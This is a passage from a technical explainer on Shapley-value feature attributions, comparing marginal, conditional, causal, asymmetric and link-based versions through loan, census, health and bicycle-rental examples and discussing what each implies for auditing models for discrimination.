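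In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland treat conditional Shapley values as the correct ones. They reason that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction f(x) when we know only the features in S. They simulated data with three or ten features and explained 1,000 predictions in each experiment.

In one study's experiment with ten skewed features, marginal attributions, which ignore correlations, differed from the true conditional ones by 1.182 on average. The best of the study's own methods reduced this error to 0.199. The original, path-dependent form of TreeSHAP did essentially no better than the marginal attributions, with an error of 1.181.

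Janzing and colleagues ran similar experiments with the opposite definition, using linear models and taking the marginal formula, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), as the correct attribution. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times with simulated data and 1,000 times with small linear models trained on smartphone movement data, and found that marginal Shapley was more accurate.

Both results follow from the choice of definition. If we calculate both versions exactly, the error that Aas and colleagues find in marginal Shapley equals the error that Janzing and colleagues find in conditional Shapley, because both errors are the gap between the two versions. These experiments show how large the gap can be and how well each estimation method works, but not which version is right.

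Conditional and marginal Shapley can differ greatly in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted the features into 12 groups of correlated features and added up the attributions in each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most under their estimate of conditional Shapley and lowered it the most under marginal Shapley. They trust the conditional result more because of their simulations, but those simulations assumed that conditional Shapley was correct.

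### Auditing a model that uses a proxy

The two versions give different answers to an auditor who suspects discrimination. Suppose a lender's model doesn't receive an applicant's ethnic group, but approves everyone from one area of a city and refuses everyone else. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The approved area contains 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the same proportions as in the earlier loan population.

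The auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to and includes group as a player. For a member of group B who lives outside the area, the prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two features sum to −0.5. The table also shows a lender that uses group directly and ignores area.

| Feature the model uses | Marginal attributions (area, group) | Conditional attributions (area, group) |
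|---|---|---|
| Area | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.35, −0.15) |
| Group | (0, −0.5) | (−0.15, −0.35) |

When the model uses only area, marginal Shapley gives the group feature a value of zero. This correctly describes the function, which doesn't use group, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model treats both groups alike. Group is correlated with area, so the model approves loans for 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

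Conditional Shapley gives the group feature a value of −0.15, which reveals the connection. In this example, the value is half the difference between group B's approval rate and the overall rate, (0.2 − 0.5)/2, so the auditor could have found the connection by comparing approval rates. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest using conditional Shapley to detect when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but they acknowledge that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find such proxies.

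Conditional Shapley also doesn't distinguish an unfair proxy from a legitimate reason. If the lender used repayment history instead of area, and repayment history had the same correlation with group, group would still get −0.15, even though many people would judge the two lenders very differently.

Conditional Shapley can hide direct discrimination, because as the correlation between area and group approaches 1, both features' attributions approach −0.25 whether the model uses area or group. Marginal Shapley assigns the whole −0.5 to the feature the model uses, whatever the correlation.

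Frye and colleagues studied a similar problem with data on 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 from 13 features, including sex. They then produced a second version that made the same predictions for 98.5% of people but depended little on sex directly. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution of sex was zero for the second version, while the conditional attributions were similar for both versions.

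They argue that models that behave alike have the same gender bias, and that marginal Shapley can hide this bias. The result shows that the second version's predictions were still associated with sex, but if men and women in the data have different incomes, any accurate model's predictions will be too. The conditional attribution doesn't show how much of that association comes from proxies for sex and how much from features like working hours, which some people would consider a fair basis for the prediction.

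An auditor can therefore use approval rates or conditional Shapley to check whether decisions are associated with group, then use marginal Shapley to find which input is responsible. Neither step shows whether the lender has a good reason to use that input. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both versions in an auditing method on four prediction tasks with US census data. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that both kinds of explanation can be manipulated, so neither is enough if the auditor can't trust the lender.

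### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on what the explanation is for, while some other researchers see two competing versions as a serious problem for Shapley explanations in general. They recommend marginal Shapley, which they call "true to the model", for understanding how a particular model works, and conditional Shapley, which they call "true to the data", for learning about the world when the model is only a tool. They think most explanations are used for the first purpose, and they support their proposal with one case study for each.

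The case study for marginal Shapley uses data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict whether borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features twice, once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting at the top of each ranking, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking.

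This result was almost guaranteed. The study measured risk in log odds, where logistic regression is linear, so replacing feature i with its average changes the output by −βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal attribution with its sign reversed. Ranking features by the size of this change will naturally do best on a test that measures the same change. The study shows that marginal Shapley values correctly capture the effect of replacing features with their averages, but not that applicants need to know this effect.

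The case study for conditional Shapley uses gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 genes, plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Conditional and marginal Shapley both found the 40 genes more often than chance, and conditional Shapley found more of them.

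Lasso often keeps one gene from a group of correlated genes and drops the others, so it can drop a gene that affects the response. Marginal Shapley then gives that gene zero credit, while conditional Shapley gives it a share. But the researchers got similar results by combining marginal Shapley with elastic net, a type of regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The study supports sharing credit among correlated genes, but it doesn't show that this requires conditional Shapley.

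Frye and colleagues give a more general reason to call conditional Shapley true to the data. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, which doesn't depend on how the model works. They checked this with a model that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from ten features, such as their use of other drugs. They retrained the model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and used the accuracy of each retrained model as the value function. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the average conditional attributions for the original model.

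Two accurate models will have nearly the same conditional explanations, even if they work differently. This is useful to a scientist who wants a result that doesn't depend on which accurate model she happened to train, but less useful to a developer choosing between the two.

An artificial example from Frye and colleagues shows how an attribution can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. They suggest thinking of its two features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and its outcome as death. Sicker patients receive more treatment and are more likely to die, but among equally sick patients, more treatment slightly lowers the risk. When Frye and colleagues averaged the attributions to measure each feature's share of the model's accuracy, marginal Shapley gave treatment a negative share. This reflects the model's behavior, since at a given severity it predicts a lower risk for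 more treatment. But the negative share doesn't mean that knowing the treatment makes the model less accurate.

### Compromises between the two versions

No method that satisfies efficiency can always give zero to unused features and also ignore the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. In the population where income and home ownership always match, the models x₁ and x₂ agree on every realistic input, so a method that ignores unrealistic inputs must give both models the same explanation. But a method that gives zero to unused features must credit only income for x₁ and only home ownership for x₂. Any compromise must give up some of one property to get more of the other.

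Yeh and colleagues propose Joint Baseline Shapley. It fills in absent features from a baseline x′, as baseline Shapley does, then multiplies the model's output by the probability (or density) p of the resulting input:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) × p(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

Rare inputs therefore have little influence. Yeh and colleagues prove that only this value function satisfies a set of axioms involving both the model and the data.

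In the loan example with (0, 0) as the baseline, 10% of applicants have a high income and no home, so v({1}) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Another 40% have both, so v({1, 2}) = 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The other two coalitions have a value of 0. The attributions are 0.25 for income and 0.15 for home ownership. Home ownership gets credit because applicants with a high income are more likely to own a home than not. The attributions add up to 0.4 rather than to the difference of 1 between the two predictions, so they are harder to interpret as shares of a prediction.

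*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), by Taufiq and colleagues, accepts the argument that we should set the model's inputs, but counts only mixed inputs that fall in a region Z of realistic cases:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

A classifier can decide whether each input falls within the region of realistic inputs. This region could contain every input whose density is above a chosen threshold, or enough of the most typical inputs to cover a chosen share of the data. Users can also define their own region.

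If we count a combination as realistic when it makes up at least 5% of loan applicants, all four combinations qualify and the result is the same as marginal Shapley. If we raise the threshold to 20%, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) qualify. Knowing that the applicant owns a home then leaves (1, 1) as the only possible input, so v({2}) = 1, and home ownership gets as much credit as income.

| Method | Income | Home ownership |
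|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Restricted to realistic inputs, 5% threshold | 0.5 | 0 |
| Restricted to realistic inputs, 20% threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Excluding unusual inputs keeps the model's most erratic behaviour from affecting an explanation, which matters most for flexible models with strongly correlated features. But someone has to decide how unusual an input must be to be excluded, and that decision can determine whether a feature the model doesn't use gets any credit.

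### What the purpose leaves undecided

Choosing a version by its purpose works well for the clearest cases, but it leaves several problems.

An applicant who asks why a model refused her wants an explanation that is true to the model, which favours marginal Shapley values. But if the model is a random forest, her attributions may depend on how it treats combinations of features that no applicant has. The goal of being true to the model doesn't settle whether an explanation should include that behaviour. Chen, Janizek and colleagues don't test this, because both of their case studies use linear models, which respond to a feature in the same way everywhere. They suggest that future work could instead rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Marginal and conditional Shapley values would then agree, and changing one factor wouldn't create unrealistic inputs.

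The purpose of an explanation may lead someone to choose conditional Shapley, but it doesn't determine how to estimate it. Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate model trained to estimate v(S) gives the same answers as exact matching if it fits a finite dataset as well as possible. Every feature would then get equal credit when all the values are unique. Limiting the surrogate's flexibility can prevent this, but the attributions then depend partly on how we limit it.

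A bank might also show the same attributions to people with different purposes, such as the applicant, the developer who maintains the model and a regulator looking for discrimination. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, and propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The checklist would tell readers which question the bank had answered, but a reader with a different question would need different attributions. For the mortgage customer in Aas and colleagues' example, one of the largest attributions would have had the opposite sign under the other method.

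## Using a causal model of the features

To compute marginal Shapley values, we change an applicant's income on the loan form and leave everything else about her as it was. For conditional Shapley values, we change nothing and look at other people with the same income. We could also ask what the model would predict if her income really changed, along with whatever depends on it. To answer that, we need a causal model, which specifies which features influence which others.

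### Observing a value and setting it

In the loan population, 80% of home owners have a high income. This figure describes the people we observe owning homes, and the usual notation is P(high income | home) = 0.8. Now suppose a government scheme gave every applicant a home. The share with a high income would then be P(high income | do(home)), and it depends on why the two features go together:

- If a high income lets people buy homes, a free home changes nobody's income, and the share stays at 50%.
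- If a hidden common cause, such as wealthy parents, leads to both, the share also stays at 50%.
- If owning a home raises people's incomes, perhaps because they can borrow against it to start a business, the share rises to 80%.

Each of these accounts could produce the same table of applicants, so we could not learn which is right by collecting more data of this kind.

### Causal Shapley values

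Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a coalition as the model's average output after someone sets the present features to their actual values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation to justify marginal Shapley, but applied it to the fields on the form, which don't influence one another. Heskes and colleagues applied it to the real quantities those fields record, which often influence one another.

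For the loan model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and an applicant with both features, only v({2}) depends on the causal model. It equals the share of applicants who would have a high income if everyone owned a home.

| Why the features go together | v({2}) | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income causes home ownership | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A hidden common cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Home ownership causes income | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
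| Each influences the other | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The model, the data and the applicant are the same in every row. The first two rows match marginal Shapley and the last two match conditional Shapley. Heskes and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, causal Shapley equals marginal Shapley if hidden common causes account for all the dependence between features, and equals conditional Shapley if mutual influence accounts for all of it.

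Other causal models give results that match neither. Take a linear model with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where x₁ causes x₂ and their correlation is ρ. The causal attributions are

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρβ₂x₁ and φ₂ = β₂x₂ − ½ρβ₂x₁.

The cause gets credit for part of what its effect does in the model. The conditional formula also gives the effect credit for part of what the cause does, through the term ½ρβ₁x₂, because observing an effect is evidence about its cause. Setting the effect gives no evidence about the cause, so the causal formula doesn't include that term.

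Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution in two. When feature i joins a coalition S, the model receives its actual value, and the absent features may shift in response. To separate these, we first insert xᵢ without letting the absent features respond:

- direct effect = E[f(x on S ∪ {i}, X elsewhere) | do(X_S = x_S)] − v(S)
- indirect effect = v(S ∪ {i}) − E[f(x on S ∪ {i}, X elsewhere) | do(X_S = x_S)]

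Suppose home ownership causes income. When home ownership joins first, its direct effect is 0 because the model ignores it, and its indirect effect is 0.3 because the share with a high income rises from 50% to 80%. When it joins second, both effects are 0. The 0.15 attributed to home ownership is therefore entirely indirect, while the 0.35 attributed to income is entirely direct. Someone who sees the two parts separately is much less likely to conclude that the model uses home ownership. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

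The main experiment uses daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Heskes and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on the date, the season and the weather, and assumed that season influences weather. They then compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and mild for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day.

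Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, mostly temperature. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature, so the explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues find this more sensible, and cite psychological research on how people compare an event with what is normal for the circumstances. But the experiment has no correct answer to check against, and they say user studies are still needed.

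### Letting causes join first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry axiom, so they no longer have to weight all joining orders equally:

φᵢ = the sum, over all orders, of w(order) × [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the set of features ahead of i, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Their usual choice gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero weight to all other orders.

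One argument against symmetry concerns redundant features. If x₁ completely determines x₂, the two carry the same information about the prediction, and symmetry requires them to share the credit equally. Someone who knows that x₁ is the cause might prefer to give x₁ all the credit.

If home ownership causes income in the loan example, home ownership must join first. It raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.8, and income then raises it from 0.8 to 1. The attributions are 0.3 for home ownership and 0.2 for income, so home ownership ranks higher even though income is the only feature the model uses. If income causes home ownership, income joins first and receives the full 0.5.

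The method has trouble when income and home ownership share a hidden cause and neither causes the other. Both orders then count, and conditional averages give home ownership a value of 0.15. Heskes and colleagues point out that this value is hard to defend as a causal explanation, because giving someone a home would not change her income. Their value function gives home ownership 0, and they note that we can also combine it with causes-first orders.

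Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicts income from census data. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Averaged over the data, sex had a relatively small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts income mainly through the features that come after it, and its asymmetric value includes this indirect contribution.

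This ranking depends on treating the entire association between sex and the later features as an effect of sex. If men and women had entered the survey in different ways, the method would count any resulting association as an effect of sex too.

We can also reverse the orders so that effects come first, which gives a test for unfair discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions. In the first, women are admitted less often only because more of them apply to the competitive department. In the second, men also benefit from referrals that the data doesn't record. The admission rates are 62% for men and 38% for women in the first set, and 64% and 36% in the second, so comparing rates would not distinguish the two sets. Frye and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and let department join before gender. Gender's attribution was close to zero for the first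 classifier but not for the second.

Marginal Shapley should also separate these classifiers, because gender helps only the second one predict once the department is known. The asymmetric test is more useful when a model relies on a forbidden proxy. If a lender's model uses only area, marginal Shapley gives ethnic group a value of zero. To use the asymmetric test, an auditor must first decide which features are fair reasons for a lending decision. An auditor who accepts repayment history but not area can require repayment history to join before group and let area join at any point. Group then gets credit whenever it joins before area and carries information about area.

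### Is it an error to credit an unused feature?

The result of 0.2 for income and 0.3 for home ownership is wrong as a description of the function f. But if home ownership causes income, the 0.3 is correct as a statement about the world, because giving every applicant a home would raise the approval rate from 50% to 80%.

*Shapley Explanations*, a review that sorts methods by the questions they answer, illustrates the difference with a loan applicant. She might ask what would happen if she resubmitted the form with a higher income, or if she actually earned more. The answers differ if she would save part of the extra money and the model also uses her savings. The review argues that a feature the model doesn't use should get zero credit for the first question, but may get some for the second.

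This justifies the 0.3 for home ownership, but not ranking it above income. Giving every applicant a high income would raise the approval rate from 50% to 100%, a larger effect than giving everyone a home. Income gets only 0.2 because it is added second, when the average has already reached 0.8. An applicant who used the attributions to decide what to change first would choose the wrong feature.

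Efficiency causes this problem because it requires the attributions to add up to 0.5, while the effects of the two interventions, 0.5 and 0.3, add up to 0.8. Causal Shapley ranks income first, with 0.35 to 0.15, but these numbers aren't the effects of interventions either. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) similarly criticizes causal Shapley values for giving a feature less importance simply because the causal graph also includes its effects.

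### Crediting links instead of features

Shapley Flow avoids this competition by giving credit to the links in a causal graph, including the links from the features to the model's output. Each link carries a feature's current value to something that depends on it. Removing a link makes its target use the feature's value from a reference case instead.

Suppose that home ownership completely determines income, so everyone with a home has a high income and nobody else does. We compare an applicant who has both features with a reference case who has neither. The prediction rises from 0 to 1, and Shapley Flow gives these credits:

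| Link | Credit |
|---|---|
| Home ownership → income | 1 |
| Income → prediction | 1 |
| Home ownership → prediction | 0 |

These credits don't add up to 1 because efficiency applies to each boundary separately. A boundary is a cut that separates the original causes from the prediction. If we cut just before the prediction, the links that cross it give income 1 and home ownership 0, as baseline Shapley does. If we cut just after home ownership, the links that cross it give home ownership all the credit, as the asymmetric method does. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dispute over unused features is partly about where to draw this boundary, and that the user doesn't have to choose one.

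To calculate the credits, the algorithm starts from the original causes and follows one path at a time to the prediction, updating values along the way. It credits any resulting change in the prediction to every link on that path, then averages over the orders in which it could explore the graph. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only method that satisfies versions of the efficiency, linearity and dummy axioms for links, along with boundary consistency, which requires a link to get the same credit at every boundary it crosses. Their way of ordering the updates replaces the symmetry axiom.

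Wang and colleagues first tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's true direct and indirect effects. Shapley Flow had no error on either. Marginal Shapley had no error on direct effects but missed the indirect ones, while the conditional and asymmetric methods had errors on both. Wang and colleagues call this a sanity check, which is fair, since Shapley Flow used the same graph that defined the true effects.

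In their example from real health data, a model uses 18 measurements per person to predict the risk of death, with data on 9,932 people. For one 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old reference case, the marginal attribution of age was 0.1 and the asymmetric attribution was 0.16. The conditional attribution was −0.26, as if being older had protected this person. People with a similar level of magnesium in their blood are usually older than 40, so when magnesium was added before age, the predicted risk reflected a higher age. Adding the true age then lowered it. Shapley Flow showed that age raises the risk both directly and through blood pressure.

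### Interventions on links

In 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues combined links with ordinary feature attributions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. An edge intervention fixes a feature's value along one link and leaves its other links alone. For example, an applicant's actual home ownership could influence her income while the model receives a random value for home ownership itself.

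The links are the players in this game, and v(S) is the average output after we fix the links in S. A link into a feature must join S before any link out of it. A feature's attribution is the total credit of its outgoing links, and these attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output.

For the loan model f = x₁, with home ownership causing income, edge interventions give 0.2 to income and 0.3 to home ownership, the same as the asymmetric method. If the lender approves only applicants who have both features, so that f = x₁·x₂, the asymmetric method gives 0.2 to income and 0.4 to home ownership, while edge interventions give about 0.17 and 0.43. Edge interventions give home ownership more because its link to the prediction can also join after the link from income, when it adds more. In the asymmetric method, home ownership always joins before we know the applicant's income.

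Sun and colleagues report smaller errors for edge interventions than for earlier methods. On simulated data with a neural network, the average error was 6.84 for edge interventions, compared with 19.80 for marginal Shapley, 58.75 for causal Shapley and 78.92 for the asymmetric method. On census data, the error was 0.12 for edge interventions and 0.21 for causal Shapley, the next best.

However, the benchmark strongly favours their method. To produce the "correct" attributions, they split each feature into several copies with one outgoing link each, applied the asymmetric method to the copies and added up the results. Ordering these copies is almost the same as ordering the links, so the benchmark nearly repeats the definition of the method it tests. The comparison shows that the other methods calculate something different, but not that they are wrong.

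Sun and colleagues also left Shapley Flow out of the comparison, arguing that it gives a feature no credit for variation that doesn't come from its causes. But in the health data, Wang and colleagues attached a separate noise source to every feature to represent this variation. A comparison with that version would have been useful.

### Larger models

Most of these methods rely on sampling, which becomes very slow with thousands of features. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adapt integrated gradients instead. They train a simple model to predict each feature from its causes. As the features move from the baseline to the input, the causes get credit for the part of a feature's change that they predict, and the feature itself gets credit for the rest.

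They compared each method's ranking of features with the actual effects of setting each feature in a simulated causal model. Their method was about as accurate as causal Shapley, and took minutes instead of hours. The test didn't measure how either method performs when the causal model is wrong, because both were given the true relationships between the features.

A second test used real measurements of gene activity in cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. Only an approximate graph was available, but their method still found the regulatory genes behind the response better than ordinary integrated gradients and Deep SHAP did. So an imperfect graph can help, at least where biologists already know a lot about which genes regulate which others.

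### When the causal graph is unknown

The main objection to all these methods is that we rarely know the causal graph. Datasets can have hundreds or thousands of features, and Frye and colleagues consider it exceedingly rare to know the full causal model behind them. Even with a complete graph, hidden causes can make some causal effects impossible to calculate from observed data.

The asymmetric method needs only the causal relationships the user is confident about, and gives equal weight to every feature order consistent with them. Sometimes the order is certain, as when the features are successive moments in a recording. Frye and colleagues used time order to explain a model that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, and found that the first 25 of the 178 time steps carried nearly all the predictive information.

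Heskes and colleagues let the user group the features and order only the groups. Absent features depend on the groups that come earlier. For each group, the user also has to say whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature affects the others in its group only if the features influence one another. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) calculates both causal and asymmetric Shapley values from this kind of input.

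Grouping features makes the method practical, but we still have to make causal assumptions within each group. If we group income and home ownership because we don't know which causes which, we have to choose between assuming a hidden common cause and assuming mutual influence. Home ownership gets a Shapley value of 0 if we assume a hidden common cause and 0.15 if we assume mutual influence.

Another response is to estimate the graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which uses patterns of independence between features to infer which ones are linked. With more features, these patterns can also reveal the direction of some links. But they can't identify the right graph in the loan example, where every causal account fits the same table. Frye and colleagues also note that algorithms for discovering causal graphs vary widely in performance.

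Wang and colleagues reply that existing methods already make causal assumptions, and that a causal graph only makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who uses marginal or conditional Shapley values to draw conclusions about the world. It doesn't apply to someone who uses marginal Shapley values only to describe a program, because the program's input fields don't influence one another.

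If several graphs are plausible, we can calculate the attributions under each of them. In the loan example, home ownership gets between 0 and 0.15 with causal Shapley values, and between 0 and 0.3 with the asymmetric method with causes first. The asymmetric attributions can also change abruptly. Suppose a model computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we add a causal link from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. Causal Shapley values are still 1/4 each when the link has zero strength, and they change gradually as it gets stronger.

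Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend the symmetric version when the causal model might be wrong, and consider the asymmetric one mainly for events with a clear order in time. Frye and colleagues advise having an expert check any causal relationship before including it, since a wrong one would cancel the method's benefit.

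## Other choices that change the answer

Two analysts can agree on how to replace absent features and still get different attributions for the same case. One might explain the model's probability and the other its final decision. They might also compare the applicant with different people or disagree about what counts as one feature, or one of them might divide something other than a single prediction.

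### Score, probability or decision

Suppose a lender calculates a score of 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant has a value of 1 for all three features, and the baseline is zero for each. Her score is 7, and the features contribute 3, 2 and 2.

If we explain the decision instead, the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. No feature reaches 5 alone, and x₂ and x₃ together reach only 4, so approval requires x₁ and at least one other feature. In four of the six joining orders, x₁ joins second or third and turns a refusal into an approval. x₂ does this only when it joins second, after x₁, which happens in one of the six orders. The table shows each feature's share of the total for several cut-offs.

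| Output explained | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Score at least 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Score at least 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score at least 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Score at least 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The lender approves her whether the cut-off is 4, 5 or 6. With a cut-off of 4, any two features are enough for approval, so all the features share the credit equally. Raising the cut-off to 5 doubles the share of x₁, and raising it to 6 returns that share to what it was at 4.

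By the linearity axiom, multiplying the score by a constant doesn't change these shares, but applying a cut-off or a curve to it can. The score has no interactions between features, but a cut-off creates them, and the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied this problem for logistic regression, which lenders use widely. The model adds up its features to get the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an event's probability to the probability that it doesn't happen. It then converts the log odds to a probability, which a lender can compare with a cut-off. Kumar and Chandran assumed two independent, normally distributed features, so marginal and conditional Shapley agree and any difference comes from which output is explained.

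We can apply their formulas to a model with an intercept of 1 and two features, each with a coefficient of 1 and a mean of 0. The features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the applicant is exactly average on both.

| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Decision (approve if the log odds are at least 0) | 0.24 | 0.09 |

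The expected log odds are 1 whether or not we know her features, so neither feature gets credit on that scale. But the probability curve flattens as the log odds rise above 0, so an unusually high value adds less to the probability than an unusually low value takes away. Uncertainty about a feature therefore lowers the expected probability, and learning that the feature is average raises it again. Feature 1 gets more credit because it varies more.

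A feature slightly below its mean can therefore have a negative attribution for the log odds and a positive one for the probability. Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with the same standard deviations and average log odds. The log odds and probability explanations disagreed about a sign in 10.7% of cases and about the most important feature in 5.5%. The log odds and decision explanations disagreed about a sign in 23.9% of cases and about the most important feature in 10.8%. The disagreement between log odds and probability almost disappears when the features vary very little, because the curve is nearly straight over the small range of log odds they produce.

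Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the lender uses, such as the decision for approvals and the probability for estimating losses. This is sensible, but attributions for the decision add up to the same total, zero minus the approval rate, for every refused applicant, however close she came to the cut-off. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cut-off can also get very different explanations.

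### Choosing whom to compare with

The reference data determines the starting value, and therefore which question the attributions answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the usual attributions as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. It also notes that there may be no possible input that produces this average.

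Merrick and Taly read attributions as contrasts with reference cases, and they want users to choose those cases deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. They base this on psychological research showing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one.

Changing the comparison group can reverse the sign of an attribution, just as changing a single baseline can. Suppose a linear score rises with income, and an applicant earns less than the average approved applicant but more than the average refused one. Her income gets a negative attribution when she is compared with approved applicants and a positive one when she is compared with refused applicants.

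Merrick and Taly found a similar reversal in census data. Their model used five features to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a surprisingly low prediction for one highly educated person. They compared this person with each reference case separately, then grouped the reference cases that gave similar attributions into five clusters.

| Reference cases | Share of the data | Average prediction | Attribution of education |
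|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |

Education seems unimportant on average because its positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. Merrick and Taly formed the clusters from the attributions, so the clusters were bound to differ to some extent. The result shows that averaging can obscure large differences, but groups that a user would naturally choose, such as people in the same job, might not show a reversal.

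The same thing happened with a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of individual comparisons. When attributions vary this much between reference cases, an average from a small sample is also unreliable. With 100 random reference cases, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1.

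A poorly chosen comparison group can produce an explanation of little use. When Merrick and Taly explained one person's prediction by drawing every census feature uniformly from its possible values, capital gains got −0.79 and the other features got almost nothing. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of people in the data. Uniform sampling compared this person almost entirely with imaginary people who had capital gains.

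To explain a loan refusal, Merrick and Taly recommend comparing the applicant with accepted applicants. Their example is a borrower with a high income whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts had a Shapley value of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt ratio each had 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, recent accounts had 0.11 and the other three had between 0.02 and 0.03. The first explanation would have suggested that those three features played no part in the refusal.

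*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also builds its method around the user's question, and assumes that anyone who asks for an explanation has a contrasting outcome in mind. But that outcome doesn't always determine the comparison group. An applicant who asks why she wasn't approved might want to be compared with all approved applicants, or only with those her own age.

### One feature or several

We also have to decide which inputs count as separate players. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, each feature gets 1/3. If we treat x₂ and x₃ as one player, x₁ gets 1/2 and the total for x₂ and x₃ falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model hasn't changed.

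Grouping features before the calculation can therefore give a different total from adding up their attributions afterwards, as Aas and colleagues did for the mortgage model. Breaking the game into unanimity pieces shows when this can happen. With either method, the group gets the full weight of a piece that lies entirely inside it and the same share of a piece that has only one member in it. The group's total can change only if some interaction involves at least two features inside the group and at least one outside it.

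This affects ordinary data because programs often store a category as several columns of zeros and ones. Suppose applicants live in either North or South, and each area has its own column. A decision tree approves people who have a high income, a 1 in the North column and a 0 in the South column. We compare an approved applicant with someone from South who has a low income. As in the product example, all three columns have to change before the model approves. Income therefore gets 1/3 if each column is a player and 1/2 if area is a single player.

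A tree that checked only income and the North column would make the same decision about every real applicant, but income would get 1/2 either way. Treating columns as players also means evaluating the model on people who live in both areas, or in neither. For most purposes, it is better to treat the columns of one category as a single player.

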